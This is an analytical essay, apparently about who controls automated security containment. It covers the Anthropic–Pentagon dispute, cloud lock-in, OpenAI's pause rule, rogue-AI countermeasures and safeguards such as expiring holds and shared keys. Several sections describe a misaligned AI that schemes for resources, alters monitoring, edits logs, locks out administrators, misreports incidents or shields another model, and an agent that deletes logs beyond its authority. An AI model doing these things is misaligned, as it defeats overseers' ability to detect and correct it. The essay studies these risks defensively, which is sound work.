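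On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. The Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, so even a customer that powerful apparently couldn't replace the model at once.

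The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. If a model refuses an instruction in the middle of an operation, an officer can't overrule it, and the supplier controls how later versions behave. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if operations depend on it and it keeps control over lawful uses.

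Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company and had no "articulable basis" for believing it would sabotage its model. The Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage.

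On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

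Henderson's distinction matters for customers in general. A customer who knows about a restriction can buy a second model for the work the first one refuses, but can't plan around a hidden restriction. The majority is also right to worry that a restriction both sides know about can still be ambiguous in an emergency. But almost every company that updates its software can influence how it behaves. If that ability alone made a supplier dangerous, the Pentagon could exclude nearly any software company.

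Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November. Until the full court acts, the designation at issue stands, and Lin's ruling against the other designation remains in force.

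Anthropic told the appeals court in March that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But the designations haven't ruined it. A funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers had also told the California court that the designation at issue there wouldn't stop defence contractors from using Claude in their other work.

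The dispute gives little support to the idea that an AI company can hold a government as a customer. Anthropic could refuse certain uses, but the Pentagon would depend on it only until it had a replacement. The Pentagon could also make other companies stop using Anthropic on military contracts, which no ordinary customer can do. A government's power to blacklist a supplier for openly refusing also harms everyone else. It makes such refusals less likely, and suppliers are among the few people who can still refuse when a ruler replaces soldiers and clerks with machines.

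### How easily can customers leave?

Competition limits a supplier's power only if customers switch. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change supplier in a year. That figure is ambiguous because satisfied customers stay as well as trapped ones.

In *Working constructively with the UK CMA*, Microsoft says it has made leaving easier and cites Azure Arc, which lets customers manage programs on several companies' clouds from one control panel. This helps a customer who wants to move a program to Amazon. But the control panel belongs to Microsoft, so a customer who used it to prepare for a dispute with Microsoft might lose access to it during the dispute.

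The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud suppliers to help customers move their data and is due to ban charges for switching from January 2027. In the earlier example, this might reduce the $2 million bill somewhat, but the 5,000 employees would still need retraining.

Some European organisations are switching providers for political reasons. The International Criminal Court (ICC) decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, because it feared US sanctions against the whole court, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. By then, its yearly chance of a suspension was probably well above 2%, so paying for an alternative made sense even if it was less convenient. The same reasoning wouldn't persuade a bakery in Rotterdam, whose risk of suspension is much lower.

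Office software may also be easier to replace than Project Harmony, the court's system for digital evidence, because moving a prosecutor's mailbox takes much less work than moving the evidence for dozens of trials. Months before the dispute over Khan's email became public, Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) warned that the court's three main partners on the project were Microsoft and two companies connected with it.

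Responding to these worries for Microsoft, Milward promised the MPs that the company would defend its government customers in US courts, and said that some of its cloud services could run disconnected for a time. He also argued that a company which willingly cut off its customers wouldn't stay in business for long. This is a good argument against the fear that Microsoft will suspend customers for its own benefit, but it doesn't help much if a government forces Microsoft to act, which was what worried the MPs. One of them, Charlie Maynard, said that Washington had a bigger stick to use on Microsoft than anybody else.

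Khan's and Nayara's cases both support Maynard, but in different ways. European officials had no direct authority over Nayara's refinery in India, yet their sanctions led an American company to switch off the refinery's email. In such cases a government can act as an operator of the supplier's system without owning or running any part of it. The company's technical power then adds to the government's power, and a customer who moves to a competitor in the same country will face the same government.

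### From lock-in to entrenchment

A company locks in its customers when leaving costs them more than staying, even if they would prefer another supplier. That makes the company richer and its customers worse off, but it doesn't entrench the company, which can still lose a lawsuit, face new regulation or have its board replaced. When Microsoft cut off services that Nayara couldn't do without, Nayara went to court and got them back two days later. Microsoft also dropped part of its business with the Israeli military under pressure from its employees and a newspaper.

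Lock-in turns into entrenchment if the trapped customers are the people who could otherwise restrain the company. The clearest examples would be a competition authority that stores its case files with the company it is investigating, or a parliament that runs its email on the company's servers. Milward told the MPs that Parliament's own digital service decides who has a parliamentary email account, much as the ICC decides who has an account at the court. That is some protection against a supplier that wants to silence one member, but it wouldn't help if the supplier suspended the whole Parliament.

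No company in these cases used its services to escape an investigation or a law. The committee that questioned Microsoft did so in public and didn't seem intimidated. A company that suspended service to its own regulator would also give every other government an urgent reason to find a new supplier, so an open threat would probably cost it more than a fine. Quieter influence is harder to rule out. Even without a threat, officials may decide not to open an investigation because they fear losing their files for a week, and there may be no record of why.

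## Could a misaligned AI or an intruder take control of the system?

The operators discussed so far have been people and organisations that somebody could in principle dismiss, sue or vote out. But the operator could also be a hacker who has taken over the system, or an AI that the owner installed to run it. Unlike the hacker, the AI may gain control without breaking in, just by being good at its job.

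### Handing over one task at a time

Suppose the clerk's firm receives 3,000 alerts a day, about the average in the Vectra survey, and each of its ten analysts can examine 50. They would have to ignore five alerts out of six, so the firm buys an AI to sort them. The AI closes most and passes the 300 most worrying to the analysts, who still make every decision about containment but now see only the cases the AI has selected.

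After the analysts have agreed with nearly all of the AI's recommendations for a year, the firm lets it choose the response as well, at first only at night. Attackers keep changing their methods, so the AI also starts drafting new detection rules for an engineer to approve. The engineer reads the first few closely. Once there are 40 a day, many building on earlier ones, the engineer approves them in batches.

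By then the AI in effect sets the thresholds, decides whom to contain and edits the exemption list. The head of security still has the title and the passwords, but the AI has become the operator. It gained that role through steps that each made the firm safer, without seizing anything and without anyone at the firm deciding to put it in charge.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect something similar inside AI companies, which they think will give AI more authority over research as it speeds the work up. They illustrate the problem with algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing a model needs to reach a given level of performance. They assume that it currently improves threefold each year, and that using AI in research would raise this to ninefold. The time t needed for one year's progress at the old pace is then given by

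9^t = 3,

so t is half a year. A safety team that needs four months to examine a new system would previously have fallen a third of a year behind. At the faster pace, it would fall behind by two-thirds of what used to be a year's progress. The ninefold figure is an assumption, but the company would also have a reason to replace each system as soon as a better one was ready, whether or not the team had finished.

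Checking a random sample of decisions is a good way to find an AI that misbehaves often, but a poor way to find one that misbehaves only in the few cases that matter most. Suppose the firm's analysts review a random 1% of what the AI does. If it makes 20 improper decisions a day, the sample will almost certainly include at least one within a month. If it makes only five a year, the chance that the sample includes any of them that year is about 5%. The chance of detection falls below 3% if the analysts recognise only half of the errors they see, which is roughly the share of planted errors that analysts caught in Bono's trial.

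People can lose control in this way even if the AI has no hidden aims. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term "slow capture" for a loss of control that takes years, as organisations come to depend on AI, their staff lose skills and oversight weakens. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in whole societies. In the firm, the rules might stay in force simply because nobody understood them well enough to change them.

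### What a misaligned AI could do as operator

A misaligned AI in the same position would be more dangerous, particularly if it were scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to follow its developers' wishes). Stix and colleagues argue that an AI might start scheming without malice, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruptions.

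In their example, a company tells an AI to improve AI research. The AI cuts the cost of training new models to a third, and the grateful developers give it more authority. But ethics reviews slow it down, and some people try to change its goal. Each time it does better by getting around such an obstacle, it becomes more likely to do so again. Eventually it might alter the monitoring systems to hide what it does. Its growing influence could look natural and beneficial to everyone around it, and by the time the developers found out what it had done, they might be unable to take back control.

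An AI that ran a containment system would already control some of that monitoring. It would also help decide what counts as an attack, and correcting an AI can look much like attacking it. An engineer who wants to replace a firm's security AI has to sign in with high privileges, copy large amounts of data and switch off security software. CISA sensibly tells defenders to watch for disabled security tools, but a rule based on that advice would flag the engineer too.

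The AI would also have some control over the records. If it writes the incident reports and chooses which log entries to attach, the board may read a convincing story about how the AI stopped an intruder who was using the engineer's account. An AI that could edit the logs might also remove evidence like the word "batch" in the Michigan case, unless the firm kept a copy that the AI couldn't access.

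Finally, the AI could decide who gets locked out. The board can dismiss a human head of security at a meeting, without signing in to anything, but replacing an AI usually requires administrators with working accounts, which the AI can disable. Somebody could still go to the data centre and cut the power, although Axios points out that a powerful AI runs on many computers at once and has no single plug to pull. Cutting the power would also leave the firm without its protection against real intruders.

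Stix and colleagues also fear, as Forethought does, that a small group of people with exclusive access to a company's best AI could use it to seize power. Outsiders might not notice in time if the AI improved through better software rather than more hardware, because there would be no new data centre to see.

An AI can be entrenched without causing a catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain, from "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. A security AI that stayed in place for three years after the board wanted it removed would meet neither definition.

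### OpenAI's pause rule

OpenAI is the best-documented example of a company giving security work to AI. It tightened its controls after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and described the changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. More powerful investigators take over as the concern grows.

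OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to either prove that the alarm is false or pause the activity.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI requires it whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools and, since 7 August, for any use of its Astra models with tools. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time it had paused development over safety concerns.

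The pause rule leaves the last step to people and puts the burden of proof on those who want the model to keep running. That makes it harder for a misaligned model to talk people out of pausing it, since doubt alone is enough to stop it. But the teams respond only to alerts that reach them. If the automated investigators dismiss a case, nobody gets paged and the 30 minutes never start, so a misaligned investigator could protect another model by failing to raise an alarm.

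Axios reports that OpenAI wants to go further, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would be automated containment in the strict sense. The company also expects AI to do most of its security work soon, including defending it against other AI models, so that its safeguards improve along with its models. OpenAI already lets AI sort alerts and plans to let it choose some responses, but it hasn't announced any plan to let AI write the containment rules unsupervised.

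The need for speed can justify autonomous shutdown in some cases. Under the present rule, up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, while the average intruder in ReliaQuest's figures starts moving to other machines after 18 minutes. The July incident gives weaker support for autonomous shutdown. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face, so the team could have spent half an hour deciding what to do and still acted in time.

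Both monitoring and a response to its findings had been missing in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had underestimated the abilities of the model that escaped and so wasn't monitoring it. A technical report the company released a week later showed that it had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

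### A tool strong enough to stop a rogue AI

If an AI did take control of its own containment system, people would need some other means of stopping it. Governments aren't well prepared for this. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They think ordinary security tools, including EDR programs and firewalls, may not be enough. Containment might also fail if the AI had gained control over significant resources before anyone detected the problem, and a security AI would control some of those resources as soon as it was deployed.

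Officials would also have to find out who was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. If officials normally relied on an AI to identify attackers and that AI was a suspect, they would need a second source.

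*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, considers what the United States could do at short notice about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. One option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Many computers might survive inside buildings, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another option is to shut down the internet, but that would cripple essential services, and internet traffic has too many alternative routes to close them all.

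The remaining option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the alternatives, but highly speculative.

A hunter/killer AI has to be strong enough to beat the rogue AI while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it may not be able to do both. Gruetzemacher likewise thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. But governments could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find on stolen machines. The hunter's extra computing power might make up for the restrictions that kept it under control.

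An off switch creates a similar problem. It would let people remove the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first. Without a switch, the vermin are safe from the rogue AI, but people can't remove them either.

The same tools would be dangerous in human hands. To stop a capable rogue AI, a program must enter computers without their owners' permission, act before anyone can object, and resist attempts to switch it off. A ruler could use the same capabilities to disable the opposition's computers. Hardware controls carry a similar risk. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorisation. Whoever issued the authorisations could deny computing power to a rogue AI, but also to a competitor or a critical newspaper that relied on AI.

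Gruetzemacher would limit how much happens automatically. Circuit-breakers that trip by themselves and reset quickly, like the automatic halts in stock trading, should handle accidents such as many AI agents setting one another off. Against a hostile AI, authorised people should take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for shutting down power grids and other critical infrastructure on a large scale, because a false positive would do so much harm.

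This division makes sense technically, but the rule for hostile AI has a political weakness. A rogue AI might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, and Gruetzemacher concedes that the only sure way to neutralise it would be to leave some containment measures in place indefinitely. Since nobody could prove that the last copy was gone, whoever held the emergency powers could always give a legitimate reason for keeping them, even if it wasn't their real motive.

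### The hijacked tool at Binance

Human intruders are a more familiar danger. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance's investigation found that they had spent months getting into its systems and had used one of the company's own AI tools in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that hackers commonly use AI and that the only new element was their use of the victim's own AI.

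The theft shows that an intruder who hijacks an AI tool gets whatever access the owner has given the tool, although no published account describes this tool as a containment system and the thieves were after money. Few programs have as much access as a containment system. A thief in control of one could lock out the security team during a robbery, or quietly put a stolen account on the exemption list.

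An intruder would find it much harder to stay in control for long. If they locked out the security team, everyone would know something was wrong, and the owner could then rebuild. Binance did so within days. According to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, it withdrew the credentials linked to the engineers whose systems were affected, and it has replaced 98% of the missing assets. An intruder who only edits the exemption list might last longer, but has to remain hidden the whole time. An AI that the owner installed has to hide only its aims, not its presence, so it could plausibly become entrenched where an intruder could not.

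### Reasons for doubt

No AI is known to have run a containment system against its operators' will. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* calls loss of control "a hypothetical state", and so far operators have kept control. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its staff noticed unwanted behaviour in a model built to work alone for very long periods. They paused access, improved the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. After the break-in at Hugging Face, staff also stopped the affected work and decided case by case what could resume.

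These episodes are reassuring about AI that someone else guards, but less informative about AI that does the guarding, because neither model controlled the accounts of the people who stopped it. An AI that successfully hid its aims would also leave no known cases, which is a reason for caution. But the absence of known cases can't count as evidence that such an AI exists, because then nothing could disprove the theory.

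A second doubt is whether one AI would ever be in charge alone. A company can have several systems watch one another, so that a misaligned one would have to fool or recruit the rest. How well this works depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. A test Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, suggests they may not. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them.

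The other 12 must have been caught between one and nine times each, so the monitor caught between 23% and 47% of attacks in an average run. If its misses had been random, only about three of the 40 attacks would have escaped all ten runs even at the 23% rate, but 20 did. Running the same monitor again therefore added little, because it kept missing the same attacks.

Monitors from different developers might have different blind spots, though they could share some if their developers used similar data and methods. Human testers can also find weaknesses. Evaluators at METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system from outside and found several the company hadn't known about.

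The most practical objection is that refusing to automate leaves fast attacks unanswered, and keeping people in charge provides little safety if the system fails to protect anyone. This argument is strong for pausing AI models, because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time but doesn't lock any person out.

The argument for automatic containment is less convincing when the AI would be disabling the accounts of the people who oversee it, because a mistake there can remove the means of correcting it. But those are also the accounts intruders most want. If the firm exempts its administrators, they can always switch off the AI, but so can anyone who steals one of their passwords.

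## Which designs keep containment open to challenge?

A firm can partly escape the dilemma over its administrators' accounts by letting the system lock an administrator out for an hour and requiring two people from different departments to approve anything longer. An intruder with a stolen password would lose access at once, but neither a security AI nor a dishonest head of security could keep the administrators out without other people's consent. Engineers have used limits like these for years to protect other systems, including website certificates and the internet's root zone.

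### Holds that expire

If every hold expires automatically unless a reviewer confirms it, delay no longer favours the operator. If the system had locked the clerk out for one hour at 02:12, the clerk could have signed in again at 03:12, well before the head of security arrived to delete the invoices.

Confirming holds takes a lot of work. In the earlier base-rate example, a company imposed about 1,020 holds a day, and only about 20 of them stopped real attacks. If each hold lapses after an hour unless a reviewer confirms it, and a review takes ten minutes, confirming them all takes 170 hours a day, or about 22 full-time reviewers. Covering weekends as well would take about 30. If holds last by default, the operator avoids this work, but the people contained lose time instead. Even one extra hour on each of the 1,000 mistaken holds would take 1,000 hours a day from employees.

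Expiry therefore gives the operator a reason to make fewer mistakes. With a good second check before containment, the same company would impose only about 29 holds a day, and one reviewer could examine them in five hours. If it kept the original detector and hired only five reviewers, they could examine 240 holds a day. The other 780 would lapse, including about 15 that had stopped real attacks.

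An intruder could exploit a one-hour limit on unreviewed holds by setting off hundreds of false alarms, so that nobody reviewed the real one in time. A dishonest operator could have software confirm every hold, or impose a new one as soon as the old one lapsed. To prevent that, the limit has to apply to the total length of repeated holds, and the reviewer has to be someone the operator can't instruct.

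### Keys in several hands

The root zone is the top level of the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A master key authenticates the keys used to sign the root zone, so that computers can detect forged entries. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the master key through its IANA function and uses it only at formal ceremonies.

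The people involved have different employers. A month or two before each ceremony, the American company Verisign sends IANA the keys that need signing for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Volunteers from the internet community hold keys to boxes inside the safes, while others hold keys to the safes. The volunteers also check the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags, one of them says in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Activating the master key normally takes the credentials of three of seven volunteers, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. Anyone can watch a recording of the February 2025 ceremony on IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025), and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs.

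A containment system could require similar consent before anyone changes the rules, the alarm threshold or the exemption list, or extends a hold. The operator could then not decide alone that a critic counts as a threat.

Requiring more keyholders to approve an action makes abuse harder but slows approval. Suppose there are seven keyholders, the operator has a 10% chance of corrupting each one, and each has a 50% chance of answering within ten minutes. If an action needs three approvals, the operator has about a 2.6% chance of corrupting enough keyholders, and there is a 77% chance that enough answer in time. If it needs five, those chances fall to about 0.02% and 23%. These figures assume that the keyholders are independent, which they aren't if they all work for the operator.

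Releasing someone from containment should require fewer people's approval than containing them. If both required three people, an operator who had locked out a critic would benefit because the critic would have to persuade three people to get back in. Letting any one keyholder approve a release would protect critics better, but a corrupt keyholder could free an intruder.

The root ceremonies have run since 2010 with few problems. In February 2020 a faulty safe lock delayed one by several days. On 11 October 2026 ICANN switched to a new master key as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN received reports of affected systems and was still assessing them when it announced the result. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

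This record is weaker evidence for containment than it may seem. The keyholders approve a routine file that Verisign prepared weeks earlier, and there is no public record of a government pressing them to sign something improper. Nobody could gather them at 02:12 to decide whether a clerk is a thief, which is harder than checking a serial number. BTW Media also warns that "ritual can imitate control", because solemn language and restricted rooms may inspire confidence while one party keeps real authority.

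A company can also divide the work among teams. One team could write the detection rules, another could impose holds, and a third, reporting to the audit committee, could release people from them. An operator who controlled only one team would find it harder to keep a critic out. This would slow handovers, and a rural hospital with nobody watching its alerts overnight can hardly staff three teams.

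Separate offices offer little protection if they answer to the same person, which is the case for the officials who would order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act. The US government proposed a similar arrangement in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but had a spare key for investigators. Two agencies would each hold half of that key so neither could listen in alone, but both belonged to the executive branch.

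### Logs that outsiders can read

To challenge a hold, a critic needs proof of what the operator did. Web browsers' protection against false certificates suggests one way to provide it. Organisations called certification authorities issue certificates, which are files that prove a website's identity. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates. The industry responded with Certificate Transparency, in which several independent organisations run public logs of certificates. Each log computes a short fingerprint from all its entries, so anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint can detect later changes to old entries. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it.

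Certificate Transparency should let a website's owner find out when an authority issues a false certificate, though it doesn't stop the authority from issuing one. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare. All twelve appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare missed every one, even though it runs such a log and offers its customers a monitoring service. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits, "We failed three times". Its software didn't raise alerts for numerical addresses, it couldn't filter out routine notices well enough, and it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because there were so many of those notices.

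Outsiders spotted the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare mishandled two reports before its team noticed a third, and Fina revoked the remaining certificates the next day. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. The discovery was partly luck, because most programs that use 1.1.1.1 to look up addresses, unlike browsers, would have accepted an unlogged certificate.

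Customers had also grown tired of routine alerts, and Yang and Nakarikanti's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* quotes one who had turned them off. Cloudflare has since stopped sending alerts about certificates it issued itself. That makes the remaining alerts more useful, but it also exempts the operator, so an insider who misused Cloudflare's issuing system might not set one off. The certificates would still be in the public logs, where another monitoring service could find them.

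Expiry can limit the damage when nobody reads the logs. One of Fina's certificates stayed valid for over three months, and the security blog Unmitigated Risk argues that requiring short-lived certificates would have reduced the exposure from months to days. The industry has voted to cut the maximum lifetime to 47 days by 2029, which will also give monitors more routine renewals to sort through.

For containment, the programs that disable accounts or isolate laptops could do what the browser does and refuse any order that independent logs hadn't recorded. Operators then couldn't contain someone or edit the exemption list without leaving a trace. The entries couldn't all be public, because a list of frozen bank accounts would harm innocent customers and help criminals learn which behaviour to avoid. Instead, the logs could publish only fingerprints of the entries, while each contained person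 would get a receipt and auditors would see the full entries.

Auditors would have a harder job than website owners, who know which certificates they ordered and can recognise a false one immediately. An auditor has to investigate whether an employee deserved to lose access.

### Small steps first, and no exemption for the operator

On 1 May 2026 CISA and its counterparts in the other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) released joint guidance on AI agents. The agencies tell organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", and to assess each action by its likely impact and how easily they can undo it. Several agents should have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person should also have to approve those with high stakes. The AI shouldn't decide which cases need a person. The agencies also advise using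 agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, rules out letting an AI agent lock people out of their jobs or bank accounts.

If the software began with the phone check described earlier and blocked only bulk downloads, the clerk could still write to the auditors. The operator would then gain much less by acting before anyone could object, but a real intruder would keep some access for longer.

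An action that is technically easy to undo can still do permanent harm. An administrator can re-enable an account with one command, but can't give its owner another chance to vote or to meet a court deadline that passed in the meantime.

Starting with a narrow step also reduces the conflict between speed and consent. An intruder may start moving to other machines within six minutes, which leaves no time to wait for three keyholders to reply. Software can take the narrow step at once, and the keyholders have until the hold expires to decide on anything broader. For attacks that a narrow step can't stop, the operator has to authorise a broader one in advance, and the keyholders can only reverse it afterwards.

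The same rules should apply to the operator. If the head of security deletes hundreds of invoices at eight in the morning, that should set off an alarm too. Nobody should be able to lift a hold on themselves, because otherwise taking the head of security off the exemption list achieves little. The firm also needs a way in if the system locks everyone out. It could keep an emergency password in a safe that takes two people to open, and notify the board whenever anyone uses it. An intruder who knows the rules could still trigger them to lock out the defenders during an attack, which is one reason to keep the first hold short.

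### Several competing systems

If a second supplier's system is already running, a board can dismiss the first operator without losing protection. Forethought recommends that governments build military AI from several independent companies' systems, so that no single company could give all of it a secret loyalty. It also wants orders to military AI to pass through several officials, so that nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. Certificate Transparency likewise uses several logs instead of trusting one.

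Two systems cost more than one, and the firm has to decide how to combine them. If either can lock someone out, employees suffer the mistakes of both. If both have to agree, fewer employees are locked out by mistake, but an intruder only has to fool one system. Competition between operators may not help the people they contain, either. A customer rejected by one bank's software can try another bank, unless the banks share a list of suspects.

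### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, above all in government, should refuse illegal orders. They want this to preserve some of the restraint that a ruler loses when AI replaces human enforcers. They call an agent loyal only to its boss an "AI henchman". It would follow the law only when getting caught would harm its boss more than breaking the law would benefit them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that the proposal builds on the established law of agency, under which people who act on someone else's behalf must still obey the law.

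O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note and withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because an AI isn't a legal person and the state may be immune. They conclude that penalties after the event aren't enough, and want governments to test whether an AI agent reliably follows the law before giving it a role in which lawbreaking could endanger life or liberty. They are less sure about requiring such tests of private companies, because this could restrict innovation and personal freedom. They also doubt that governments should avoid AI agents altogether, partly because officials may need trusted AI to oversee other AI.

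A law-following agent could refuse to lock out a legally protected whistleblower, but it would offer less protection against a government that can change the law. Russia's parliament passed a law that gave the regulator its filters. Human enforcers can hold back even when an order is legal or its legality is unclear. Hackenberg did so in Leipzig without first establishing that an attack would be unlawful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also raises the problem that laws written for people may allow acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed and scale.

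A simple playbook that disables an account whenever a score passes 80 can't take the law into account. To get a system that can, the operator would have to hand the decision to a more capable but less predictable AI. That AI would also be hard to test. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) still describes law-following AI only as "plausibly desirable".

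### Chips that need a licence

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module that would block a data-centre AI chip from running without a licence key that "the manufacturer (or a regulator)" renewed periodically. If nobody acts, an expiring hold ends and the person regains access, whereas an expiring licence stops the chip. The issuer could therefore cut someone off by not renewing the licence, without accusing them of anything.

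Several parties could share the power to renew. If k of n parties must sign each renewal, then n − k + 1 of them can stop the chip by refusing. With five parties, if all must sign, any one of them can shut the chip down. If one signature is enough, all five have to refuse, which protects the chip's owner but might take too long if a rogue AI were using the chip. If three must sign, three refusals stop the chip.

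CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Only a few allied countries would have to coordinate, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. Ordinary commercial chips aren't designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists tampering by states among the open problems. Licences might therefore bind companies sooner than governments. In a later report, CNAS (2024) acknowledged that mechanisms built into hardware can be undesirable as well as desirable. Its example of a desirable one was the security module in Apple's phones, which helps deter theft and block unauthorised programs.

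### Who could stop the operator from removing the safeguards?

If a certificate authority opted out of public logging, other companies' browsers would reject its certificates. Most containment systems have no outside party with that kind of power. For example, a head of security who needs a second signature to extend a hold may still be able to edit the software that enforces this requirement.

If the operator is a company, its security supplier could build the limits into the product so that customers can't change them, and a regulator or insurer could require this. The supplier would then have more power over its customers, so someone else would have to check the supplier, much as outside monitors check certification authorities.

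If the operator is a misaligned AI, the safeguards need to be out of its reach. An AI that controls the clock can extend a hold, and one that writes the case summaries can mislead the reviewers. An AI can't open a safe, so physical keys offer some protection, though it might persuade the people who hold them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an employee who asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, though the employee had no authority to request this. The agencies therefore advise denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

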